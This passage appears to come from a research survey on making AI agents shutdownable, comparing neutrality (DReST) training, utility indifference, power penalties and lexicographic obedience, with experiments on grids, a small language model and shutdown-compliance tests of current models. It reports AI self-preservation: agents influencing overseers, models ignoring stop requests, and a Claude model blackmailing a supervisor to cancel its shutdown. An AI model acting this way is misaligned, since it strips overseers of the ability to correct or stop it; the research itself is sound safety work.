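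They use two scores to judge the results:

Neutrality score = −Σₗ Pr(l) × log₂ Pr(l)

Usefulness score = Σₗ Pr(l) × E(C | l) / max E(C | l)

Here Pr(l) is the probability that the agent's life has length l, and C is the value of the coins it collects, with later coins counting for slightly less. The Neutrality score uses entropy to measure how random the agent's choice of length is. With two lengths, the score is 1 if the agent chooses each half the time, about 0.47 if it chooses one 90% of the time, and 0 if it always chooses the same one.

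The Usefulness score compares what the agent collects with the most any agent could collect in a life of the same length. Suppose half an agent's lives are short and half are long. If it collects 1 of 2 coins in each short life and 3 of 3 in each long one, it scores 0.5 × 1/2 + 0.5 × 3/3 = 0.75. An agent that always chose the short life and collected both coins would score 1, even if a long life offered many more.

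The Neutrality score measures only how randomly an agent chooses when it is certain which length each option leads to. A high score is therefore different from Neutrality itself, which means never accepting a worse outcome to shift probability between lengths.

### From one grid to unseen ones

In Thornley and colleagues' main grid, a run lasts four timesteps, or eight if the agent presses the delay button. The best coin the agent can reach is worth 2 in a short run and 3 in a long one. Thornley and colleagues trained ten agents with DReST and ten with an ordinary reward for collecting coins, each for 131,072 runs.

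The ordinary agents nearly always pressed the button. The DReST agents pressed it about half the time, then collected the best coin available for the episode length they had chosen. They learned to collect coins about as quickly as the ordinary agents but ended up slightly less useful.

Thornley and colleagues also addressed the objection that developers may not know m, the most an agent could achieve in a given time. They removed m from the formula and varied the value of one coin while keeping the other at 1. The Neutrality score stayed above 0.5 for every value from 0.1 to 10, so the agents still chose their less favored length at least 11% of the time. A rough estimate of m may therefore be enough.

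These agents learned a separate rule for every situation in one grid, so their behavior there doesn't show how they would behave in another. Cullen and colleagues therefore trained neural networks on 976 grids and tested them on 200 others, none of which was a rotated or reflected copy of a training grid. They used PPO and A2C, with five training runs for each combination of algorithm and reward function.

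They also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on 400 written descriptions of a similar choice. Each offered five options, such as pressing the button and collecting the more valuable coin. The 1,000 test descriptions had the same form but used coins with higher values.

| Test | Reward | Neutrality score | Usefulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same grid as in training | Ordinary | 0.20 | 0.94 |
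| Same grid as in training | DReST | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Unseen grids, PPO | Ordinary | 0.00 | 0.67 |
| Unseen grids, PPO | DReST | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Unseen grids, A2C | Ordinary | 0.00 | 0.64 |
| Unseen grids, A2C | DReST | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Unseen descriptions, language model | Ordinary | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Unseen descriptions, language model | DReST | 0.97 | 1.00 |

In unseen grids, the DReST agents were 11% more useful than the ordinary agents when both were trained with PPO, and about 17% more useful when both were trained with A2C. With PPO, the ordinary agents' usefulness fell from 0.95 on the training grids to 0.67 on the new ones, while the DReST agents' fell from 0.89 to 0.74. Cullen and colleagues suspect that choosing at random kept the DReST agents from memorizing the training grids.

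The agents' randomness carried over to new grids somewhat better than their usefulness. With PPO, the DReST agents' Neutrality score fell from 0.85 on the training grids to 0.75 on the new ones. An agent that chose one length about 79% of the time would score 0.75. Variety in the training grids made a large difference. In shorter PPO runs, DReST agents trained on only 34 grids scored 0.52 for Neutrality on unseen grids. Adding rotated, reflected and shifted copies of the training grids raised this to 0.81.

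The language model's results look better, but its test was easier because it differed from training only in the numbers. The model chose the best long-life option 436 times and the best short-life option 564 times, and never chose a worse one. It took longer to reach full usefulness with DReST than with the ordinary reward.

### Choosing lotteries rather than lengths

An agent that chose at random whether to resist shutdown would be dangerous. The argument from POST to Neutrality is meant to rule this out for agents that choose between lotteries. Thornley and colleagues call the argument somewhat speculative and propose testing it in grids where the delay button works only some of the time.

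Cullen and colleagues tried something similar with their language model. They gave it 100 prompts in which it could influence the person who decides when to shut it down. In their example, the options are:

| Action | Chance of early shutdown | Coins if early | Chance of late shutdown | Coins if late | Expected coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the overseer alone | 90% | 21 | 10% | 46 | 23.5 |
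| Influence the overseer | 25% | 8 | 75% | 30 | 24.5 |

The model trained with the ordinary reward chose to influence the overseer 91% of the time, compared with 47% for the DReST model.

This is a large drop, but a neutral agent would never influence the overseer here, because leaving the overseer alone earns more coins whether shutdown comes early or late. A rate of 47% is close to what picking between the two answers at random would produce. The model may have learned to answer randomly whenever a question offers an early shutdown and a late one, a behavior that Thornley and colleagues expect advanced agents to avoid.

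The result doesn't refute their argument, which concerns agents competent enough to notice that giving something up to bias a coin toss is self-defeating. A small model whose DReST training included no probabilities may not be that competent. The wording may also have contributed to the result, because the option to influence the overseer includes the phrase "maximise expected value".

A further test could offer the model two options with the same odds of early shutdown but different numbers of coins. If the model chose the option with fewer coins half the time, that would suggest it handles lotteries badly in general. If it always chose the option with more coins, general trouble with lotteries would be a less plausible explanation for the 47% result.

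### What neutrality gives up

Thorstad objects that neutral agents perform badly when a longer life would let them do more good, and that the loss has no upper limit. He considers a grid where a life lasts two timesteps, or five if the agent presses the delay button. Suppose a short life is worth 2 coins and a long one 1,000. An ordinary agent presses the button and collects 1,000, while a DReST agent presses it half the time and averages 501. If the long life were worth a million coins, the DReST agent would average about half a million fewer than the ordinary agent. Both agents have a Usefulness score of 1, because the score doesn't count the coins an agent misses by choosing a short life.

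Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their score differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense. Thornley and colleagues chose this score deliberately, because if the score were the number of coins, the best agent would always choose the long life, and they want to avoid training that preference.

A defender can also reply that Thorstad's example gives the agent certainty about its lifespan. An agent choosing between lotteries would follow Neutrality+, the rule that adds up its prospects at each lifespan and ignores how likely each lifespan is, so it wouldn't need to toss a coin. It would make good use of whatever time people gave it, and people who wanted more work could leave it running.

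Suppose people let the agent have the long life 90% of the time. Without any tampering, it collects an average of 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 2, or about 900 coins. An ordinary agent might give up 1 coin to raise its chance of a long life to 99%, and would average about 989. The neutral agent therefore averages 89 coins fewer than the ordinary agent, instead of 499 fewer.

This reply reduces the loss but doesn't put a limit on it. If the long life were worth a million coins, the neutral agent would lose about 90,000. Whether that is a real loss depends on why the agent's life was short. If people stopped the agent because it was doing harm, they wouldn't want the extra coins. If it stopped because of a fault it could easily have prevented, Thorstad's objection holds. The reply also assumes that the agent follows Neutrality+, and Cullen and colleagues haven't tested this directly yet.

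A heavy power penalty can lose more than neutrality does. Turner's model-free agents never reached their goal once the penalty's weight was above 1, and the SafeLife agent stopped moving. In Thorstad's grid, an agent that refused to move would collect nothing, even in a short episode. A neutral agent gives up the chance to gain extra time but still works in the time it has.

A lighter penalty reduces reward much less. In one set of SafeLife tests, AUP earned 98% as much reward as PPO while causing just over half as many side effects. But as the long life becomes more valuable, an AUP agent with a fixed penalty weight will eventually disable the switch, while a neutral agent will leave it alone and give up more coins.

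### Shutdown tests on current language models

Companies generally don't build their models to any of these designs, so shutdown tests on current models show what ordinary training produces. In the math-problem study by Schlatter and colleagues described earlier, the resistance ended when a team at DeepMind gave clearer instructions. Thorstad reports that it also ended when the team told the models that they were being shut down so a more capable system could replace them, and that they would be wiped out. A model with a strong desire to survive should have resisted more after hearing this. The result suggests that the models were trying to finish their task, although the explanation may also have made the request clearer.

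Thorstad also describes an Anthropic experiment in which Claude 4 learned from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. Claude threatened to expose the affair unless the supervisor canceled the shutdown. Here the model tried to prevent a shutdown, which differs from ignoring a request to stop.

*ShutdownMod* tests compliance on a much larger scale. It inserts requests to stop into recordings of agents at work and gives the model a tool for checking whether a request is genuine. The experiment comprised 63,000 tests, covering seven models, 50 tasks from each of three collections of software work, six wordings of the request and ten insertion points in each recording.

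Models rarely failed to comply. The failure rate was 0.8% on SWE-bench Verified, 1.4% on SWE-chat (a set of real conversations with developers), and 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2. The highest rate for any model was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B on Terminal-Bench 2. GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3% on all three.

Much of the resistance depended on what the models believed about the request. Without the checking tool, Qwen's rate on Terminal-Bench 2 rose to 47.5%, and Fable 5's rose from zero to 23%. The researchers also planted fake requests in files that the models read while working. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which rarely ignored genuine requests, stopped for 26 of 32 fake ones, while Qwen stopped for none. A model that carries on because it suspects a trick may not object to a real shutdown.

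Doubt about whether the request was genuine doesn't explain every failure, since 61% of the failures on SWE-chat came after the tool had confirmed that it was. In about a quarter of the SWE-chat failures, the model's stated reason was that the task came first, but that may not be the actual cause of its behavior. Some models agreed to stop but chose the command for postponing shutdown.

Even a perfect score would reveal little about the structure of a model's preferences. A compensated agent would stop when asked, but so would an agent with a strong enough aversion to resisting or one that liked to obey. The tests also don't check whether a model would prevent a request from arriving, so an agent that manipulated its user into never asking it to stop would count as fully compliant. The goals in *ShutdownMod* all come from the recorded tasks, so the results may not apply to an agent pursuing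 a harmful goal that it acquired in training.

The failure rates are also hard to translate into preferences. Thornley defines a lack of preference as choosing at random. A model that failed to comply in 4% of tests might fail at random in every situation, or it might reliably fail in 4% of situations and comply in the rest. To tell these apart, researchers would have to repeat the same request many times at the same point in the same task.

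If the model chose at random, researchers would then need to make carrying on slightly more rewarding. An indifferent model would start to resist every time, while a model with a preferential gap might still choose at random. *ShutdownMod* provides a rough version of this test, because a model has less left to do near the end of a task. On SWE-bench Verified, failures rose from 0.3% in the earliest part of the recordings to 1.2% in the last, and more models said they were nearly finished. On Terminal-Bench 2, however, failures peaked in the middle and fell to 1.9% at the end, partly because the models became less suspicious of the request. The value of finishing and the model's trust in the request changed together, so the test can't separate their effects.

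A test of Neutrality would need to control what the model gains or loses by resisting shutdown. Cullen and colleagues' overseer prompts do this by stating the odds and the number of coins for each option. Researchers could give such prompts to more capable models and vary how many coins the model must give up to influence the overseer. An agent that maximizes expected coins would stop influencing the overseer only when it had to give up more coins than it expected to gain. A neutral agent would stop as soon as it had to give up a single coin at each trajectory length.

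## Cases where the approaches disagree, and what combining them does

Power aversion, utility indifference and neutrality often lead to different behavior when an agent can do harm, or avoid shutdown, without giving anything up to stay running longer. Thornley discusses several such cases for neutral agents. The comparisons below with the other designs are inferences from those designs' definitions.

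### Gathering resources

Suppose an agent that wants paperclips can take over some idle servers before it starts work. The servers would let it make one more clip whether its life is short or long, and taking them doesn't change the odds of either. A neutral agent will take the servers, because it does better at every length. So will a compensated agent, because the servers make normal operation more valuable. Only a power penalty gives the agent a reason to leave them alone. The servers would help with many other goals, so an AUP agent won't take them if the penalty is worth more than one clip.

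Removing an agent's stake in shutdown also means the threat of shutdown no longer deters it. In Thornley's example *Work or Steal*, an agent wants to increase its user's bank balance. Working earns $1 and carries a 1% chance of early shutdown. Stealing earns $2 and carries a 99% chance. If the agent is still running at the next timestep, it earns another $100 either way.

An agent that maximizes the expected balance will work, because it expects about $100 from working and $3 from stealing. A neutral agent will steal, because stealing earns $1 more whether its life is short or long. A compensated agent compares $102 with $101 and also steals.

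Thornley accepts this drawback but points out that people can shut the agent down and retrain it. If the retrained agent values the stolen $2 at nothing, working is better at both lengths. This is a good answer for thefts that people notice and can reverse, but not for harm that is irreversible by the time anyone presses the button. A power penalty may not help either, because the money goes to the user and the agent's own abilities may hardly change.

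### A factory on top of the off switch

In Thornley's *Paperclip Factory*, a neutral agent builds a factory at the most convenient site, which happens to be on top of the only shutdown button. No other plan makes more clips, so the agent gives up no clips by blocking the button. The condition that resisting shutdown is always costly (ReSIC) therefore fails.

Thornley calls this resistance accidental because the agent would have left the button alone if it had been somewhere else. People can guard against this by providing several ways to shut the agent down, so that it is very unlikely to block them all by chance. This gets harder as the agent's projects grow, because an agent that builds on every convenient site will block more switches.

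Suppose the second-best site would yield one clip fewer at every length. Neutral and compensated agents will still build over the button. An AUP agent will choose the other site if it looks far enough ahead to see that building over the button would keep it running and the penalty for this exceeds one clip.

Causal indifference, in which the agent imagines that something outside its control decides whether the button is pressed, may or may not give the agent a reason to build the factory elsewhere, depending on what it imagines. If it imagines the button being pressed despite the factory, the factory makes no difference to its shutdown. But *Human Control* applies the method to the person's request. If the agent imagines people requesting shutdown and then being unable to reach the button, it has a reason to build elsewhere.

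### When survival is a sign of power

ReSIC can also fail because of what an agent would learn from surviving. Thornley's *Evidence of Power* changes one number in the original paperclip case. If the agent resists shutdown and survives, it takes its survival as a sign that it is powerful, so it expects to make 10 clips at the second timestep instead of 2. The last row of the table comes from a version that Thornley considers more realistic.

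| Action | Chance of a short life | Clips in a short life | Chance of a long life | Clips in a long life | Sum over both lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 90% | 1 | 10% | 3 | 4 |
| Resist with many resources | 10% | 0 | 90% | 10 | 10 |
| Resist with few resources | 89.99% | 0 | 10.01% | 11 | 11 |

Allowing shutdown is better in a short life and resisting is better in a long one, so Neutrality doesn't settle the choice. Thornley concludes that a neutral agent may resist. Under Neutrality+, which adds up the expected clips at each length, the agent will resist if a clip counts equally in both lives.

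Thornley gives four reasons to expect little trouble from such cases:

- Surviving after allowing shutdown is good news too, because it suggests that people will let the agent pursue its goals. Agents will probably be less certain about this than about their own power, so this news should matter more.
- Surviving after a feeble attempt to resist is stronger evidence of power than surviving after a serious one. The agent will therefore prefer the feeble attempt, which raises its chance of a long life by only 0.01 percentage points.
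- The evidence matters less as the agent becomes surer of its own power and of how people will behave, but resisting always takes resources.
- People can make resistance more costly.

The second reply is the strongest, and a short calculation supports it. If an agent has a 90% chance of surviving and would then expect to make 10 clips at the second timestep, it must already expect that it could make at least 0.9 × 10 = 9 clips there on average. Suppose it learns nothing about its power from choosing to resist or from surviving after allowing shutdown. It would then expect at least 1 + 9 = 10 clips in a long life after allowing shutdown, which is no worse than resisting. Allowing shutdown is also better in a short life, so Neutrality would require the agent to allow it.

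The case with many resources therefore needs an extra assumption, such as that people spare only weak agents. When the agent has a 10.01% chance of surviving, the same calculation gives a minimum of just 1.1 clips. Survival can then be very good news, but only because the attempt will probably fail.

Compensation under the original formula has the same weakness. It values each action by what the agent would expect if nobody pressed the button, which is 3 clips for allowing shutdown and 10 or 11 for resisting. Causal indifference avoids this problem because, if something outside the agent's control decides whether it survives, survival is no evidence of power and resisting only loses a clip. Neutrality+ and causal indifference both add up the agent's prospects in different futures without weighting them by probability. But the neutral agent treats the length of its life as evidence, while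 the causally indifferent agent learns nothing from the imagined press.

A penalty for resisting could also stop an agent from resisting shutdown. An agent that maximizes expected clips expects 1.2 from allowing shutdown and 9 from resisting with many resources, so the penalty must exceed 7.8 clips. For the neutral+ agent, a penalty of 4 clips at each length is enough, because it lowers the sums for resisting to 2 and 3.

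### Agents that create other agents

An agent might build other agents simply because more of them can make more clips. Thornley notes that the agent could easily copy itself and that exact copies would also be neutral. To make a capable agent that isn't neutral, it would probably have to train one, and would then have the problem of getting the new agent to do what it wants. People could also watch for such training more easily than for every possible kind of resistance.

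These points apply to agents built from scratch. An agent that can hire or instruct an existing system doesn't need to train anything, and that system may not be neutral.

Whether neutrality favors building a disobedient helper also depends on which clips the first agent values. Suppose it can build a helper that stops when asked, after making 5 clips, or one that ignores all requests and makes 50. If the first agent values every clip that results from its actions, the disobedient helper is better however long the first agent runs, so neutrality favors building it. In Thornley's formal examples, the agent values only clips made before its own shutdown, so it wouldn't count any the helper made afterwards. A trained agent might value those later clips too.

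*Human Control* suggests a way to repair this, since its model counts a system as shut down only when its subagents have shut down too. If designers measured the length of a life the same way, a disobedient helper would mainly make a longer life more likely, and a neutral agent wouldn't give up anything for that. The designers would still have to track every subagent during training, including any the agent had hidden.

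The other designs don't fill this gap reliably. A compensated agent has no reason to make its subagents obedient, and AUP can give an agent an incentive to build machines that nobody controls. Causal indifference does better, because the agent prepares for a shutdown request that its subagents would also have to obey.

### Shutdowns that take work

Switching off an advanced system may involve more than cutting its power. *Human Control* gives the example of a system that runs an electricity network, where a sudden stop could be dangerous. Ideally, the system would stop influencing the world and hand control back responsibly.

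According to Thornley, one advantage of neutral agents over compensated ones is that neutral agents don't act as if shutdown will never happen. In the earlier machinery example, a neutral+ agent, like a causally indifferent one, would keep the stop function, because the damage in a short life far outweighs the small gain in a long one. But this works only if the agent minds the damage. An agent that cares only about paperclips will leave the stop function out to make one more clip.

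Getting an agent to repair a broken shutdown button is harder still. The repair uses up resources and makes an early shutdown more likely, so neither a neutral nor a compensated agent has a reason to do it. AUP may even discourage the repair, because it changes what the agent can expect to achieve compared with doing nothing and leaving the button broken. Designers would have to make the agent value a working button for its own sake. For a neutral agent, that value only has to outweigh the resources the repair takes.

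Designers must also decide what counts as shutdown. Thornley suggests it could be the moment when the agent receives a particular signal. A robot destroyed by a car hasn't received the signal, so neutrality doesn't prevent it from avoiding cars. Suppose a trash-collecting robot is certain to receive the signal at the fifth timestep. If it crosses a busy road immediately, it has an even chance of earning 4 or nothing. If it waits for a gap, it earns 3. Shutdown comes at the same time either way, so the robot compares expected earnings and waits, because 3 is more than the 2 it would expect from crossing immediately.

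Under this definition, anything the agent must do after the shutdown signal, such as handing over an electricity network, comes after the trajectories that POST covers. The agent would need a separate reason to do it.

### What a small aversion adds to neutrality

Combining neutrality with an aversion to resisting shutdown works better than using either alone. In the original paperclip case, resisting loses one clip at the first timestep and raises the chance of reaching the second from 10% to 90%. The table shows what happens as the second timestep becomes more valuable.

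| Clips made at the second timestep | Expected clips if it allows shutdown | Expected clips if it resists | Penalty needed without neutrality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.8 | more than 0.6 |
| 200 | 21 | 180 | more than 159 |
| 20,000 | 2,001 | 18,000 | more than 15,999 |

A neutral agent doesn't need a penalty in any of these cases, because the clip it would lose by resisting is enough to make it allow shutdown. If resisting took no resources, the neutral agent would choose at random, and a penalty worth a hundredth of a clip would make it allow shutdown. In the middle case, an agent that maximizes expected clips would then need a penalty of more than 160 clips.

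This explains Thornley's remark that even a "weak and patchy" aversion would make ReSIC true in more situations. A weak aversion is enough because the neutral agent doesn't weigh it against the value of a longer life. A patchy aversion doesn't apply to some methods of resistance, but most of these will still take time or energy. Together, the aversion and the use of resources can therefore deter resistance, except where a method uses no resources and the agent has no aversion to it. People can narrow this gap by pledging to stop trading with agents that resist.

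A weak aversion isn't always enough. If the site over the shutdown button yields 5 more clips at every trajectory length, the aversion must be worth more than 5 clips. But it only has to outweigh this side benefit, however valuable staying on would be.

Under utility indifference, too, when tampering is free, the compensated agent has no preference between tampering with the button and leaving it alone. A slight aversion to power makes it leave the button alone. The designer must add this aversion to the utility function for normal operation, because the compensation would cancel an aversion that applied only after a press.

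Adding an aversion to tampering makes an agent violate another condition of the First Theorem, Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation. With this aversion, a neutral agent violates both that condition and Completeness, and a compensated agent violates both that condition and Option Set Independence.

### Penalties that undo neutrality

A badly chosen power penalty can make a neutral agent resist shutdown. Suppose the agent would have 10 units of ability if it kept running, and its designer deducts one paperclip for each unit of expected loss compared with its starting state. In the original paperclip case, an agent that allows shutdown has a 90% chance of losing these abilities, so the penalty is 9 paperclips. Resisting reduces the chance to 10% and the penalty to 1.

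If the agent incurs the penalty when it acts, the penalty applies however long its life turns out to be:

| Action | Short life | Long life |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 − 9 = −8 | 3 − 9 = −6 |
| Resist | 0 − 1 = −1 | 2 − 1 = 1 |

Resisting is now better at both lengths, so Neutrality itself makes the agent resist. This wouldn't happen if the agent incurred the penalty only when it lost its abilities. Both actions would then lose 10 in a short life and nothing in a long one, and allowing shutdown would still be better by one clip at each length.

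AUP works well with neutrality when doing nothing allows shutdown, because AUP then penalizes only resistance. If the agent must carry out its own shutdown, AUP penalizes shutting down, and the conflict with neutrality returns.

A penalty on holding power works better when the agent is also neutral about when it is shut down. On its own, a heavy penalty makes an agent seek shutdown, but a neutral agent doesn't prefer a shorter life, so any downside to causing a press of the shutdown button is enough to stop it. The penalty still discourages it from taking over the idle servers, because having them makes it worse off for any given length of life.

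### Ranking deference above the task

A designer can cap the value of the task and make the penalties larger than the cap, instead of relying on neutrality. Aran Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* does this with five separate goals. In each round, the agent can wait for a person's approval, act without it or shut itself down. The example weights below meet the paper's conditions when the task is worth between −10 and 10 and the smallest low-impact penalty above zero is 0.1.

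| Goal | Score | Example weight |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | 1 for waiting for approval, −1 for acting without it or shutting itself down | 340 |
| Access to the switch | Minus any change in the chance that the off switch works, compared with doing nothing | 230 |
| Truthfulness | 1 if everything the agent tells people is true, otherwise −1 | 220 |
| Low impact | Minus the average change in a set of auxiliary measures, compared with doing nothing | 210 |
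| Task | Ordinary reward | 1 |

The agent maximizes the weighted sum. With these weights, even the smallest low-impact penalty removes 21 points, more than the 20-point gap between the best and worst task results.

Nayebi proves that in a single round, the best policy always waits for approval when it can, leaves the switch's chance of working unchanged, tells the truth and avoids any low-impact penalty. Within these limits, it does the task as well as possible. This rules out building the factory on top of the switch, because that would change people's access to it. But the same formula gives the agent a reason not to repair a switch that is already broken, and the agent has to ask before every action.

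A second theorem allows for errors in what the agent has learned and how it plans. With the example weights, the chance of a violation is at most about 1.1 times the sum of the planning error and four times the error in the agent's estimate of its total score. If both errors are 0.01, the limit is about 5.5%. Keeping the estimate's error to 0.01 requires great accuracy, since the total score can reach 570.

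The theorem for many rounds makes a much stronger assumption. The agent values a reward one round later at γ times its face value, and each of three safety margins must exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum of the weights, with the task counted at its maximum. One margin can't exceed the low-impact weight, and the sum is more than four times that weight. So 2γ/(1 − γ) must be below 1/4, which means γ must be below 1/9. With the example weights, γ must be below about 0.0005. The guarantee therefore covers only agents that care very little about the future, and this impatience lets them avoid the Third Theorem but also keeps them from being useful.

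The theorem also assumes that every subagent inherits the five goals, because the model defines creating a subagent that way. Checking other agents afterwards can't replace this assumption, because Nayebi proves that no program can determine, for every possible agent, whether it will ever violate the safety conditions. Checking a limited number of steps is feasible.

The design breaks Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation, because the agent scores lower for acting without approval even if the outcome is the same. It keeps Completeness, since every possible history has a score. It also keeps Option Set Independence, since the comparison with doing nothing doesn't depend on which actions are available.

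### Giving shutdown absolute priority

A cap on each round's reward doesn't limit what an agent can gain over many rounds. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) uses a similar problem to argue that no finite bonus for obedience is large enough.

In this model, the agent gets the bonus for obeying an instruction to shut down or to stay on. Suppose disobeying could gain it up to 10 on each task. A bonus of 15 is enough for one task but not for two, and since the number of tasks has no limit, no finite bonus is always enough. An infinite bonus would make the agent useless, because infinity plus 5 equals infinity plus 8, so the agent couldn't tell a better task result from a worse one.

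Benavoli and colleagues therefore propose a lexicographic ranking, in which the agent first compares two options by whether they follow the shutdown instruction and considers the task only if they tie. Such preferences are called *non-Archimedean* because no number of completed tasks is worth as much as obeying the instruction once.

This ranking violates Continuity, a standard axiom of expected utility theory, but Continuity isn't one of the shutdown theorems' conditions. If the agent cares about whether it shuts down but not about how that came about, it can meet all six conditions of the First Theorem. The theorem then implies that, after an instruction to shut down, the agent will help bring about its own shutdown, which is what people want.

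The agent may still try to prevent people from giving the shutdown instruction. It can obey whichever instruction it receives, so the first comparison is a tie. If it could get more done by staying on, it has a reason to persuade people not to ask for shutdown. The instruction is a given in the model, so the model doesn't cover this kind of manipulation.

The incomplete preferences in the title of Benavoli and colleagues' paper are people's preferences. Someone who must choose between two options she can't compare may choose differently each time. A robot that is certain it knows her preferences will treat this as irrational and stop deferring to her. Benavoli and colleagues propose letting people answer that they can't compare the options, and having the robot keep several utility functions instead of one. The robot's own preferences then violate Completeness too, but what it lacks is a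 preference between some tasks, and this doesn't make it neutral about when it is shut down.

The paper mentions only briefly that designers can combine incomplete preferences with lexicographic rankings. One way to do this for shutdown would be to give the agent no preference between lives of different lengths. Among lives of equal length, it would first prefer those in which it didn't resist shutdown, and then those with more paperclips. Resisting would then be worse at every length, even in *Evidence of Power*. This agent would break both Completeness and Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation.

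Absolute priority is hard to apply under uncertainty. Benavoli and colleagues describe a robot that ranks "do not kill" above everything else and might refuse to drive to fetch coffee, because any drive could kill someone. They consider shutdown an easier case, because the instruction is clear and other systems can make stopping safe, as when a pilot takes over from an autopilot.

It isn't always clear whether an action counts as resisting shutdown, since that depends partly on what people want. An agent that gave absolute priority to not resisting could refuse useful work because of a tiny chance that it counted as resistance. A neutral agent with a modest aversion avoids this problem, though it may still resist when the side benefits are large enough.
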